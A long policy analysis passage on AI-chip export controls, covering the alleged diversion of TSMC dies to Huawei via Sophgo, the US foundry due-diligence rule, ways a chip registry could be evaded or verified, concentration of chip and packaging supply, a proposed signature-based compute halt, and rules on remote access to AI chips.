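In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made wafers for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. An August 2026 letter from John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, says Sophgo ordered them as if they were its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips to China that were at 7 nanometres or below and could be used for AI, according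 to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

Sophgo denies the accusation. It says it obeys the law and has no direct business links with Huawei, and it sent TSMC a report on its own investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*.

Nobody has published an exact count of the dies. Moolenaar puts the value of the wafers at roughly $500 million, a figure from the newsletter SemiAnalysis. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips through front companies. TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei* relays a Reuters figure of nearly 3 million. These figures are compatible, since they imply a price of about $170 to $250 a die, but they may share sources.

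At the H100 server price quoted earlier, the same $500 million would have bought only about 14,000 finished GPUs. Huawei still had to pay for memory, packaging and boards, and its processors are weaker than NVIDIA's. Even so, deceiving a foundry looks like a much cheaper way to get large numbers of processors than smuggling servers.

In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the US investigation. US rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, which would be $1 billion on $500 million of wafers. BIS has imposed very different penalties in other cases:

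- Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, received a penalty of $252.5 million for about $126 million of shipments to the Chinese foundry SMIC, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*.
- Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for about $72 million of sensors and software sent to Huawei. It had reported the violations itself, according to Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026).
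- Seagate paid $300 million for more than $1.1 billion of hard drives sent to Huawei.

Moolenaar's letter still called TSMC's penalty "potential", 22 months after the discovery.

### The wrong customer, correctly recorded

If a registry had covered these dies, TSMC would have enrolled each one by wafer and position and signed the transfer to Sophgo, and Sophgo would have signed for the delivery. Every statement would have been true, because TSMC did make the dies and Sophgo did order them. The registry could also have required the names of the circuit's designer and end user, but Sophgo would have supplied them.

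The dies might never have entered the registry. A registry of AI chips needs a rule for deciding which chips are AI chips. If the foundry applies that rule using the customer's description, a customer can keep a chip off the registry by understating its performance. The New York warehouse workers allegedly did something similar by relabelling finished GPUs.

Missing entries might have aroused suspicion later. If the registry had covered all large dies and required a packaging event within 90 days of delivery, and Huawei had packaged the dies at a plant that did not report to the registry, Sophgo would soon have had hundreds of thousands of overdue dies. Sophgo could have avoided this by finding a packager willing to sign false entries, or by reporting that the dies were in storage for an unreleased product.

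The registry would have added little to the investigation after the teardown. TechInsights or BIS could have looked up an identifier in the die and found Sophgo's name. But TSMC already knew which customer had ordered which design, and *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) summarises a Reuters report in which sources said that Sophgo's chip matched the one in the Ascend 910B.

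A suspicious salesperson might have noticed that something was wrong with the order. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* accepts that a foundry can't tell who originally developed a design, but argues that this order should have raised alarms. The die had tens of billions of transistors and must have been very expensive to develop, yet it came from a little-known company affiliated with a designer of bitcoin-mining hardware. TSMC has since become more careful, and in 2025 it dropped the Singapore company PowerAIR after an internal investigation.

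### The foundry due-diligence rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded to these weaknesses with a rule that took effect on 16 January 2025. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why the old checks had failed. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but some chips with fewer transistors also exceeded the legal performance limits. A customer could also order a die just below the threshold and have another company package it into something more powerful. Contracts sometimes prevented foundries from studying a customer's design file, and performance is hard to judge even from the file.

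The new rule reverses the burden of proof. It covers logic chips made on a 16/14-nanometre process or a finer one, or with non-planar transistors. When a foundry or an outside packager exports such a chip, BIS presumes that it is a restricted data-centre chip and that the exporter needs a licence, whatever the destination. The exporter can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- **A trusted designer.** The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including NVIDIA, AMD and Apple. Other designers based in Taiwan or certain allied countries could count as "authorised" if they gave the foundry information to pass on to BIS. Under the January 2025 text, a designer that wants this status after 13 April 2026 must apply for full approval, and the status ends 180 days after it applies.
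- **Packaging by the foundry.** The foundry packages the chip outside Macau, China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- **Packaging by an approved company.** An outside packager on a second list, which began with 24 companies, makes the same attestation.

Packages without high-bandwidth memory have higher limits in later years, of 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

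The foundry estimates a die's transistor count by multiplying its area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. The counts for all the dies in a package are then added. If the assumed density is 90 million transistors per square millimetre, a 300-square-millimetre die counts as 27 billion and passes by itself, but two such dies in one package count as 54 billion and fail. The method is crude, but it relies on facts that the foundry and the packager can measure themselves, so the customer has less opportunity to lie.

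CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, agrees that foundries had found it very hard to detect false claims about performance. It concludes that the rule greatly reduces this risk but gives foundries the heaviest compliance work.

Sophgo would probably have failed under the rule. As a Chinese company, it could not have become an approved or authorised designer, so it would have needed an attestation from TSMC or an approved packager. Neither could honestly have given one for a die of that size in a package with high-bandwidth memory, unless the package somehow had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

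A better-disguised customer, such as a front company in Taiwan with hidden Chinese owners, might still have passed as an authorised designer, at least until BIS reviewed its application. The foundry has to complete a vetting form for such customers, which covers warning signs such as a freight company listed as the final destination or someone overpaying. It also sends BIS a quarterly report of the products and quantities sold. A registry could improve on these totals by listing the dies in each package, so that BIS could see whether any had failed to reach the packager that vouched for them.

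The rule may also no longer work as written. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that the rule contains no licence requirement of its own. It relied on the worldwide requirement in a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce that regulation. Warren complained that BIS had issued guidance on 31 May and 17 June 2026 without addressing the problem. She acknowledged that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had testified that supplying AI chips to a Chinese front company would break US rules, but said he had not confirmed that BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement.

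Moolenaar's August letter was more cautious. It called the situation an ambiguity and said that, to the committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule. It asked BIS to confirm in guidance that the requirement still applied, or to write it into a new regulation. The regulations still included the procedure for joining the approved lists that month, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 748*. A foundry that follows a rule voluntarily may stop if compliance would lose it a large order, so the uncertainty would matter to any registry that used the same test to decide which dies to enrol.

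### Hiding output in the yield

The foundry rule assumes that the foundry wants to know the truth and will report it. A foundry that wants to make unrecorded accelerators could leave whole wafers out of the registry, but inspectors might notice if it bought more blank wafers than it declared. Misreporting the yield would be harder to notice.

A material balance compares what entered a plant with what left it. For dies, the calculation is:

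unexplained dies = wafers × dies per wafer − good dies − faulty dies

For example, a foundry might process 100,000 wafers in a year, each with room for 60 very large dies, for a total of 6 million candidate dies. If 71% of them work, the foundry has 4.26 million good dies. Suppose it declares a yield of 70%, or 4.2 million good dies and 1.8 million faulty ones. The declared figures add up to 6 million, so no dies appear to be missing, but the foundry has 60,000 undeclared good dies, enough for 30,000 accelerators with two dies each.

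The signatures on all 6 million records are valid. Requiring foundries to enrol faulty dies, as suggested earlier, does not prevent the fraud, because the foundry decides which dies to call faulty.

Chance alone would not explain the difference. If each die had an independent 70% chance of working, the number of good dies in 6 million would typically vary by only about 1,100. But outsiders don't know the true rate. It changes as engineers adjust the process, and a product's yield in one quarter is a poor guide to what it should be in the next.

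Whether a die counts as faulty also depends partly on the definition. A die with a few broken processing cores may fail the test for the most expensive model but keep most of its computing power. A foundry could truthfully record such dies as failures and use them anyway. To build another 30,000 accelerators in the example, it would need to salvage only about 3.4% of the 1.74 million dies that really failed.

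If the foundry had to keep every faulty die for a year, inspectors could pick entries at random and ask to see the dies. One in 30 of the dies listed as faulty would be missing, so 89 requests would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Storage would not be a problem, because a die of 800 square millimetres cut from a standard wafer weighs about 1.4 grams, and 1.8 million of them weigh roughly 2.6 tonnes.

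The foundry could fill the gaps with dies from undeclared wafers. Supplying 60,000 substitutes would take 1,000 extra wafers. Inspectors may also be unable to read the number fused into a dead die. They would therefore have to count wafers as well as scrap, and check that each substitute carried the right identifier.

### Counting the memory

Records from other companies provide a stronger check, because the foundry can't edit them. If each package has eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the 30,000 undeclared accelerators need 240,000 stacks from another company. An honest memory maker would report delivering 17.04 million stacks, while the declared accelerators would account for only 16.8 million.

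The registry's operator could find this difference by adding up the entries, without visiting a plant. Because the two companies report separately, a false yield figure no longer makes the totals match. This is probably the best argument that a registry can help against a dishonest foundry, and it applies equally to an ordinary database.

However, a company that both makes and packages the dies can tell a lie that is harder to detect. It can report the true die yield and claim that 30,000 finished packages failed their final test, which would account for both the missing dies and the missing memory. The table leaves out real packaging failures to keep the numbers simple.

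| | What happened | Records with a false die yield | Records with false packaging failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good dies | 4,260,000 | 4,200,000 | 4,260,000 |
| Faulty dies | 1,740,000 | 1,800,000 | 1,740,000 |
| Packages assembled | 2,130,000 | 2,100,000 | 2,130,000 |
| Packages reported as failures | – | 0 | 30,000 |
| Accelerators declared | – | 2,100,000 | 2,100,000 |
| Memory stacks accounted for | 17,040,000 | 16,800,000 | 17,040,000 |
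| Difference from the memory maker's records | – | 240,000 | 0 |

The false packaging failures are only 1.4% of all packages, which might not look suspicious. Inspectors can again catch the deception by checking the scrap. If the company also had 60,000 genuine failures, a third of the packages on its list of failures would be missing, and asking to see eight chosen at random would give inspectors about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. The company might assemble dummies from faulty dies and scrap memory, so inspectors would have to examine the packages closely.

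Several other circumstances defeat the memory check even when the company lies only about its die yield:

- **Collusion.** The memory maker also knows its own yield better than anyone else, and could leave 240,000 stacks out of its records by understating it.
- **Stockpiles.** At 17.04 million stacks a year, 240,000 stacks are about five days' supply. A company could set that many aside before the registry opened.
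- **Salvage.** Technicians may be able to recover stacks from failed packages or old accelerators. A company could also fit six stacks instead of eight and accept lower performance.

Huawei's Ascend 910C, the successor to the 910B, suggests that an accelerator can combine parts with very different histories. TechInsights took apart several samples and found components from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. The memory was from an older generation, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). A registry that began with current production would have no record of it.

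Collusion would be risky for a memory maker with many honest customers, since one employee could expose both companies. But at $35,000 each, 30,000 accelerators would sell for about $1.05 billion. With a fine of twice that amount and a 25% chance of being caught, the rate Epoch AI assumed for smuggling, the expected fine would be about $525 million. Fines alone might not deter a company, though it would also risk losing access to the US technology in its plants. Neither threat would deter it much if its own government had ordered the deception.

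### Keys for undeclared chips

An undeclared accelerator can have a valid identity. NVIDIA signs the certificates for its GPUs' device keys, and the cryptography doesn't limit how many it signs. A checker who relied only on NVIDIA's certificate would accept an undeclared GPU as genuine. Looking it up in the registry as well would reveal the problem, because the GPU would have no entry.

The maker could avoid this by giving two GPUs the same identifier and key. One could go to Malaysia, where it would answer every ping and pass every inspection, while the other ran in China. The registry would contain a single entry, consistent with every check. Checkers would discover the second GPU only if it also answered a challenge or someone found the hardware.

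Someone with a copy of the key could set up the kind of decoy that Tee and Happel worry about without a second GPU and without extracting the key from the chip. The fingerprints they propose would make this fraud harder, but only if someone other than the maker recorded them.

It isn't clear whether chipmakers keep copies of the root keys they put in their chips. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 assessment of processors for confidential computing, argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly retain the root keys for every processor they ship, but acknowledges that this is speculation. NVIDIA says it never exposes a GPU's key to software or the host computer, but that assurance covers the finished chip, not what happened on the machine that put the key there.

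Newer ways to prove a processor's location still depend on trusting the chip maker. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes a protocol that combines an attestation from the processor with one from a separate security chip in the data centre. The protocol defends against a dishonest operator, but assumes that the makers' keys and supply chains are sound. Intel's system of ownership statements also relies on an Intel-signed document that lists the processors in each machine.

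Keys matter mainly when an undeclared chip has to pass for a declared one, because a buyer who intends to run the chip in secret doesn't need a certificate.

### Changes to the design

The maker also controls the circuits. A designer could add a hidden command that makes one GPU report another's identifier, or weaken the random-number generator in order to recalculate every device key later. A foundry could make similar changes to the masks, the templates used to print circuits on the wafer. Ordinary factory tests would probably miss these changes, because they check whether the chip performs its intended functions, not whether it has others.

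If ten governments ran the registry as a permissioned ledger, it would still have the oracle problem, because the ledger cannot check whether an entry matches the physical chip. It would accept an entry that listed a working die as faulty, or one for a GPU with an unrecorded duplicate or an altered circuit. All ten computers would accept the entry because they had received the same false statement, and additional computers would only repeat the same checks.

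### Ways to verify the maker

Resident inspectors would be the most direct remedy for underreporting. They could count wafers as they enter the production line, copy the results from the test machines before anyone edits them, and take custody of the scrap. They would also have to retest some of the rejected dies, because a foundry could adjust its machines to fail good ones. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees, so one post at each of 24 plants, slightly more than Shavit counted in 2023, would need about 120, which is affordable. Persuading the foundries, and the governments that host them, to let outsiders watch their most secret processes would be harder.

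A shared key ceremony would limit the maker's power to issue certificates. Several organisations would jointly create the signing key, with its shares divided among them. If a certificate needed four of six shares, NVIDIA could not certify a GPU by itself. The registry could hold enough shares to block a certificate, and refuse to sign unless the GPU matched an enrolled package. For 5 million accelerators a year, it would have to sign about once every six seconds, so software would do the signing.

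This would prevent surplus certificates, but the maker could still load one certified key into two GPUs. Preventing that would require each GPU to generate its own key internally and never release it. Outsiders would then have to trust the key-generating circuit, which the maker also designed.

Imaging can reveal some changes to a circuit. TechInsights used a teardown to establish that TSMC had made Huawei's die, but a teardown usually destroys the chip. If 1% of GPUs were altered, inspectors would have to tear down 299 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At $35,000 each, that would destroy about $10.5 million of hardware, and examining the tens of billions of transistors in each GPU would cost far more. Inspectors would also need a trustworthy reference to compare the images with. If the designer added the hidden circuit, it would appear in the official drawings too.

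Another method, called IRIS, photographs the circuit without damaging it by shining infrared light through the back of the silicon. Infrared light has a wavelength of about a thousandth of a millimetre, which is too long to show individual transistors in an advanced chip. IRIS can therefore confirm the general layout but could miss a small alteration.

Apple combines several of these checks when it prepares servers for Private Cloud Compute, its online service for AI requests from Apple devices. According to its 2024 description, Apple takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing each server, then checks the server again when it arrives at the data centre. Several teams compare data from independent sources, and an outside observer monitors the process. Apple issues a certificate for the server's keys only after these checks. A chip registry would also benefit from inspecting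 chips before certifying them. But Apple designs the processors, owns the servers and runs the checks, so the process protects Apple from dishonest suppliers better than it protects outsiders from Apple.

Kilbourn, Bellemare, Huang and Gao want to reduce that dependence with "trustless supply chains", in which people could verify finished hardware without trusting its maker. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working towards processors of this kind. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the initiative's plans include open designs, IRIS inspection, and a signing chip that gets its key from a PUF. The signing chip has a four-year development programme, and the full processor still needs a feasibility study. The assessment describes such hardware as "years away".

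A signing chip is also far simpler than an accelerator, so inspecting it is more realistic. A registry could eventually require one on every accelerator board, so that each board had an identity the GPU's maker did not issue. Someone would still have to make sure nobody moved the signing chip to another board, and a foundry could build undeclared accelerators without one.

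## Can a ledger change who controls the supply of chips?

Even if inspectors, shared signing keys and imaging made every entry in a chip registry accurate, the registry would only record the chips that a handful of companies had chosen to make, for customers they had chosen to serve. Those companies would still control the plants if many governments ran the registry together.

### Who makes the chips

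TSMC took 69.9% of the world's foundry revenue in 2025, up from 64.4% in 2024, and Samsung was second with 7.2%, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan. In its annual report, TSMC gives its own share as 40% because it compares similar sales with a $305 billion market that also includes packaging, testing and companies that manufacture their own designs. Neither figure isolates the advanced processes that accelerators need. TSMC's share of those is probably higher, since processes of 7 nanometres or finer brought in 79% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

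Advanced packaging is one of the tightest points in the chain. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in July 2026 that the company's CoWoS capacity remained "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry figures for CoWoS capacity of over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026) gives more than 130,000 for 2026 and 200,000 for 2027. The lower 2026 figure may be an average for the year and the higher one a year-end rate.

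Intel offers a rival packaging technology, EMIB-T. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) reports analysts' estimates that EMIB-T capacity will be equivalent to 15,000 to 20,000 wafers a month in 2027, which would be 6% to 9% of Intel and TSMC's combined capacity.

Accelerators also depend on the three companies that supply NVIDIA with high-bandwidth memory. Each Blackwell accelerator needs eight stacks of this memory, so a packager without enough stacks cannot finish accelerators even if it has plenty of processor dies.

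A few customers also account for much of the demand. TSMC's largest customer provided about 19% of its revenue in 2025, up from 12% in 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Surpasses Apple to Become TSMC's Largest Customer Amid AI Boom*. TSMC calls this customer only "client A". A Taiwan News report that user nl reposted on the forum SemiWiki identifies it as NVIDIA, because NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said it was TSMC's top customer. Adding the report's figure for "client B", presumably Apple, brings the two customers' combined share of revenue to about 36%.

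TSMC is also building abroad. The table combines its annual report with 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, an account of its October 2026 earnings call.

| Location | What the plants make or will make | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first plant | 4-nanometre chips | Volume production since late 2024 |
| Arizona, second plant | 3-nanometre and finer chips | Installing equipment; production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
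| United States, later plants | Four more chip plants and two for advanced packaging | One chip plant under construction, the rest planned |
| Kumamoto, Japan | Chips from 40 down to 3 nanometres | One plant in production, a second under construction |
| Dresden, Germany | Chips from 28 down to 12 nanometres, too coarse for leading accelerators | Under construction since 2024 |
| Taiwan | 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging | Planned for the next few years |

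### What a shared ledger leaves to the producer

Imagine that ten governments run a perfect permissioned ledger of packaging orders and deliveries. One month might go like this:

1. Customers sign orders for 130,000 wafers of CoWoS packaging. TSMC can package 100,000.
2. TSMC sets the price, which all ten governments can read.
3. TSMC decides which orders to fill. It gives its largest customer everything and a start-up half of what it wanted.
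4. TSMC turns away a customer whose ownership looks suspicious.
5. The US government orders TSMC to stop work for another customer. TSMC obeys, although that customer's order is still valid on the ledger.
6. TSMC packages the wafers, delivers them and signs the delivery entries.

The ledger can record all six steps, but it does not make any of the decisions in the middle four.

Companies and governments made similar decisions in 2026. TSMC reallocated advanced capacity during the shortage, and Amazon's chip unit received more 3-nanometre capacity (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). The investment bank Morgan Stanley expects AMD to use more CoWoS packaging capacity in 2027 and NVIDIA's share to fall (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*).

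Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC is considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20%, which TSMC has not confirmed. Customers who want advanced wafers beyond their initial allotment might pay up to 25% more. Supply-chain sources heard TSMC assert its bargaining power increasingly openly in the October earnings call, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*.

Chip designers can refuse customers too. NVIDIA reportedly said in November 2026 that it would stop selling AI chips to buyers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

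The November 2026 rule extends the government's control over foundries. According to National Law Review, a foundry now needs a licence to export a restricted AI chip to any destination if BIS has neither approved nor authorised the chip's designer. This appears to settle Senator Warren's doubt about whether the foundry due-diligence rule had a working licence requirement.

Governments can also decide not to act. According to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had favoured putting Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but that the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not. Better records might have strengthened the four agencies' case, but Commerce would still have made the decision.

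The only real power the ledger's members would have is to reject entries. If customs agencies stopped unregistered accelerators at the border, the ten governments could refuse to register chips until TSMC treated the start-up better. But that leverage would come from the customs agencies, and the governments would have just as much of it with an ordinary database.

A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, could hold a deposit from TSMC and pay it to the start-up if the wafers did not arrive. But TSMC would have to agree to this, and a supplier with more orders than capacity has little reason to. If another customer offered 25% more for the same capacity, a deposit worth 10% of the order would not change TSMC's choice. A larger deposit might, but TSMC would still have to obey a government order.

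### A crisis over Taiwan

TecnoAndroid reports that all of TSMC's packaging capacity is in Taiwan, so the company has to fly wafers there from Arizona. A blockade of the island would therefore probably stop the supply of most new accelerators, including many with American-made dies.

Copies of the ledger in ten countries would survive, but nobody could use them to package wafers. They would become more valuable as records, because governments that wanted to ration or requisition chips could see who already had them.

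If another power occupied the plants, it might also get the foundry's signing keys and could enrol new chips with valid signatures. The ledger's other members could revoke the keys, which would keep those chips off the registry without stopping production. Losing foreign equipment and maintenance would be a more serious obstacle. Congress is trying to use the same dependence on foreign suppliers against China's own chip industry. The Match Act, which Eastland reports is also heading for the annual defence bill, would restrict the tools that companies such as ASML of the Netherlands can sell to China and require US permission to service restricted tools.

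New plants will reduce the exposure slowly. TecnoAndroid gives an estimate of 260,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2028, double the end-2026 figure, with the new capacity split between Arizona and Taiwan. If half of it went to Arizona, and Intel met the analysts' estimate of 40,000 to 45,000 wafers, a little over a third of the two companies' combined capacity would be outside Taiwan. Packaging in Arizona would still need silicon interposers, the layers that connect dies and memory in a CoWoS package. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, has agreed to make them, but Tom's Hardware expects its production to ramp up only in the first half of 2028.

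### Buterin's weekly signatures

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes using signatures to control whether chips can run, rather than only to record their history. Every accelerator for industrial use would contain a small trusted chip. Three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, would each publish a signature once a week. The accelerator would keep running only if its trusted chip received all three.

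Buterin's proposal is meant to make it possible to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years if AI systems seemed close to causing a catastrophe. He would turn to it only if legal liability for harm proved too weak.

The scheme is all-or-nothing because the signed messages do not include a device identifier. If the three bodies sign the message "week 14 of 2028", their signatures work in every accelerator, and anyone who has them can pass them on. The bodies therefore have no practical way to keep one country's data centres running while stopping another's. If they signed "unit 7F31, week 14 of 2028", they could authorise each chip separately. The operating licences that Representative Foster wants for advanced GPUs would probably allow this.

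The bodies could still cheat by announcing a halt and secretly sending signatures to a friendly army, which would have no reason to share them. Buterin's optional addition addresses this by making the trusted chip also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures were on a blockchain, so the army could not use them until everyone else could copy them. This is a better use of a public blockchain than most, because the scheme depends on publication. A transparency log might also work if its witnesses published everything they signed.

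Requiring all three signatures gives each body a veto over the world's AI computing and makes accidental halts more likely. If each body had an independent 0.1% chance of failing to sign in any week, the chance of at least one accidental halt in a year would be 1 − 0.999^156, or about 14%. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce this to about 0.02%, but two bodies could then keep the accelerators running over the third's objection. A grace period of a few days would be a simpler way to prevent accidental halts.

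The scheme depends entirely on manufacturers, who would have to fit the trusted chip, load the right public keys, and make sure the accelerator could not run without the chip. If they could update its software, they could also remove the check. Buterin expects governments to exempt their own militaries from safety rules, and thinks a hardware mechanism would make such exemptions difficult. But a defence ministry could order accelerators without the trusted chip. Buterin suggests random inspections, which would reveal this only if inspectors could enter military data centres.

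Covering enough chips would also take years. Suppose every new accelerator had the mechanism, the world's AI computing power doubled each year, and nobody retired old chips. The scheme would then cover half of the total computing power after one year, 90% after 3.3 years and 99% after 6.6 years. If manufacturers outside the scheme supplied more than 10% of new computing power, coverage would never reach 90%. Buterin calls the idea a stopgap because he assumes that a laptop can probably do after five years what once took a supercomputer. By the time the scheme reached 99% coverage, it might therefore have lost much of its value.

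### How concentration helps a registry

Few plants make suitable chips, which limits a ledger's power but would make a registry easier to start. Packaging is also concentrated enough that TSMC alone could enrol most leading accelerators. The United States has considerable influence over TSMC, which gets 75% of its revenue from customers headquartered in North America. Having to register each package would be a small burden compared with the foundry rules that TSMC already follows.

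This argument is sound for enrolment, though it will weaken as production spreads. TecnoAndroid reports that Amkor, UMC and ASE are seeing more demand for packaging and testing because TSMC has no spare capacity. Enrolment is also the easiest part of a registry, because it happens at chip plants, which are far fewer than resellers and data centres.

Public allocation records on a ledger could help expose favouritism, but they would show only how chips were allocated and not the reasons. If TSMC filled one customer's entire order but only half of another's, competitors, journalists and regulators could ask why. The favoured customer might have ordered earlier, paid in advance or submitted a design that was easier to make.

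Publishing orders could also encourage customers to exaggerate them. If TSMC received orders for 130,000 wafers but had only 100,000 to allocate, and it divided them in proportion to order size, a customer that ordered the 30,000 it wanted would get about 23,000. If it ordered 39,000 instead, it would get about 28,000, and customers that had ordered only what they needed would get less.

TSMC is unlikely to publish its allocation records voluntarily, since it does not even name its two largest customers in its accounts. A regulator could collect the records in confidence, and they would be most useful where the law gave some buyers priority. For example, the Gain AI Act, which NVIDIA lobbied Congress to drop in 2025, would have given American companies priority over Chinese companies in buying AI chips. A regulator would have needed allocation records to enforce it, but an ordinary database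 would have been enough to hold them.

### Chips that a registry would miss

The roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 already have owners, whom the registry's operator would have to persuade or compel to declare their chips. Manufacturers could make registration a condition of repairs, software updates or further purchases, which would work well on large cloud companies but badly on anyone whose chips were in China. At the growth rate assumed for Buterin's scheme, these older chips would make up an eighth of the world's computing power after three years, so the unregistered share would shrink if new chips were properly registered.

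Chinese accelerators could become a more lasting gap in a registry's coverage. The United States already restricts sales to Huawei, so it has little left to threaten Huawei with if it ignores a US registry. Huawei's and Cambricon's chips have less computing power than Western accelerators and use more electricity, according to Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*.

Two estimates suggest a rough ceiling on how much of China's computing power comes from such chips. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that smuggled chips were about a third of the computing power inside China a year earlier. If both shares held at once, rented and smuggled chips would each provide a quarter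 of the total, and lawful imports and Chinese-made chips would together provide the other half. The estimates have different dates and methods, and the smuggling figure is very uncertain, so the true ceiling could be well above or below a half.

A registry at TSMC could cover any dies that Chinese companies still obtained there, but not dies from a Chinese foundry unless Beijing ordered the foundry to take part. China also continues to buy chipmaking machines. Eastland reports that ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, although its machines also make chips for uses other than AI.

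### Renting instead of buying

Renting lets Chinese companies use registered chips without moving them. Telepolis.pl, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, rented servers in Indonesia with about 2,300 NVIDIA chips. The deal was reportedly worth up to $100 million, and the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer. A ping would have confirmed that the chips were in Indonesia. The Institute for Progress expects remote access to grow to a third of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2027.

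The Commerce Department's rule, announced on 16 November 2026 (the 17th according to The Standard), is meant to close this gap. Besides the new licence requirement for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, it covers data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing to companies from China and other restricted countries.

The threshold for a large amount is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power in US export rules. This equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). INF Tech's deal covered three times as many chips, and they were newer and faster.

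The rule also applies to some chips that data centres have already installed. A foreign data centre that begins to provide restricted access after receiving its chips needs authorisation from BIS. Those that already provided it have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. BIS can therefore impose requirements on installed chips without a registry, though it still has to find out how they are being used.

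Chinese companies may find ways around the threshold, which applies to a single data centre or to linked ones that share computing resources or workloads. A company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres would have 7,000 without exceeding the threshold at any of them. It could not easily train one large model this way, because using the centres together would link them, but it could run many smaller jobs. The rule also excludes computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, if the parties file a notice with BIS.

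Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity at overseas data centres before the rule arrived, according to a Reuters report of 12 November cited in The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). After the announcement, China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures".

The November rule controls remote access mainly through conditions on the chips. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate the access itself, through licences and penalties. For nearly twenty years, BIS has not treated cloud computing as an export (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. The AI Overwatch Act, another measure that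 congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the defence bill, also contains provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies.

NVIDIA's limit is looser than the government's. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to one Chinese company and stay under NVIDIA's 50% limit, even though that is more than six times the BIS threshold. A registry could help BIS find data centres large enough to exceed its threshold, but officials would still need customer contracts and ownership records to learn who was using the chips.

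### What could change control

More producers would give customers alternatives. The number of chip designers is already growing. NDTV Profit cites a JPMorgan report that NVIDIA had more than 80% of leading AI developers' agreements for future computing in 2023 to 2025 and now has 39%. But a developer that designs its own accelerator may still need TSMC to make it. Building a rival foundry takes years, and TSMC intends to compete for the business. When analysts asked about Terafab, a chip plant that Elon Musk is planning, TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, said that TSMC would have to operate any plant it used there. TSMC's own plants in Arizona spread the risk of a crisis over Taiwan and bring more production under US law, but TSMC still controls allocation.

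Long-term contracts can change allocation sooner. A customer that reserves capacity for five years has a legal claim to it, and a supplier with guaranteed income can afford to build more. TSMC's $2 billion interposer contract with GlobalFoundries is an example, with TSMC as the buyer. But only large companies can commit billions of dollars in advance, so these contracts may leave even less capacity for newcomers. A ledger could show which capacity was taken, but courts would have to enforce the claims.

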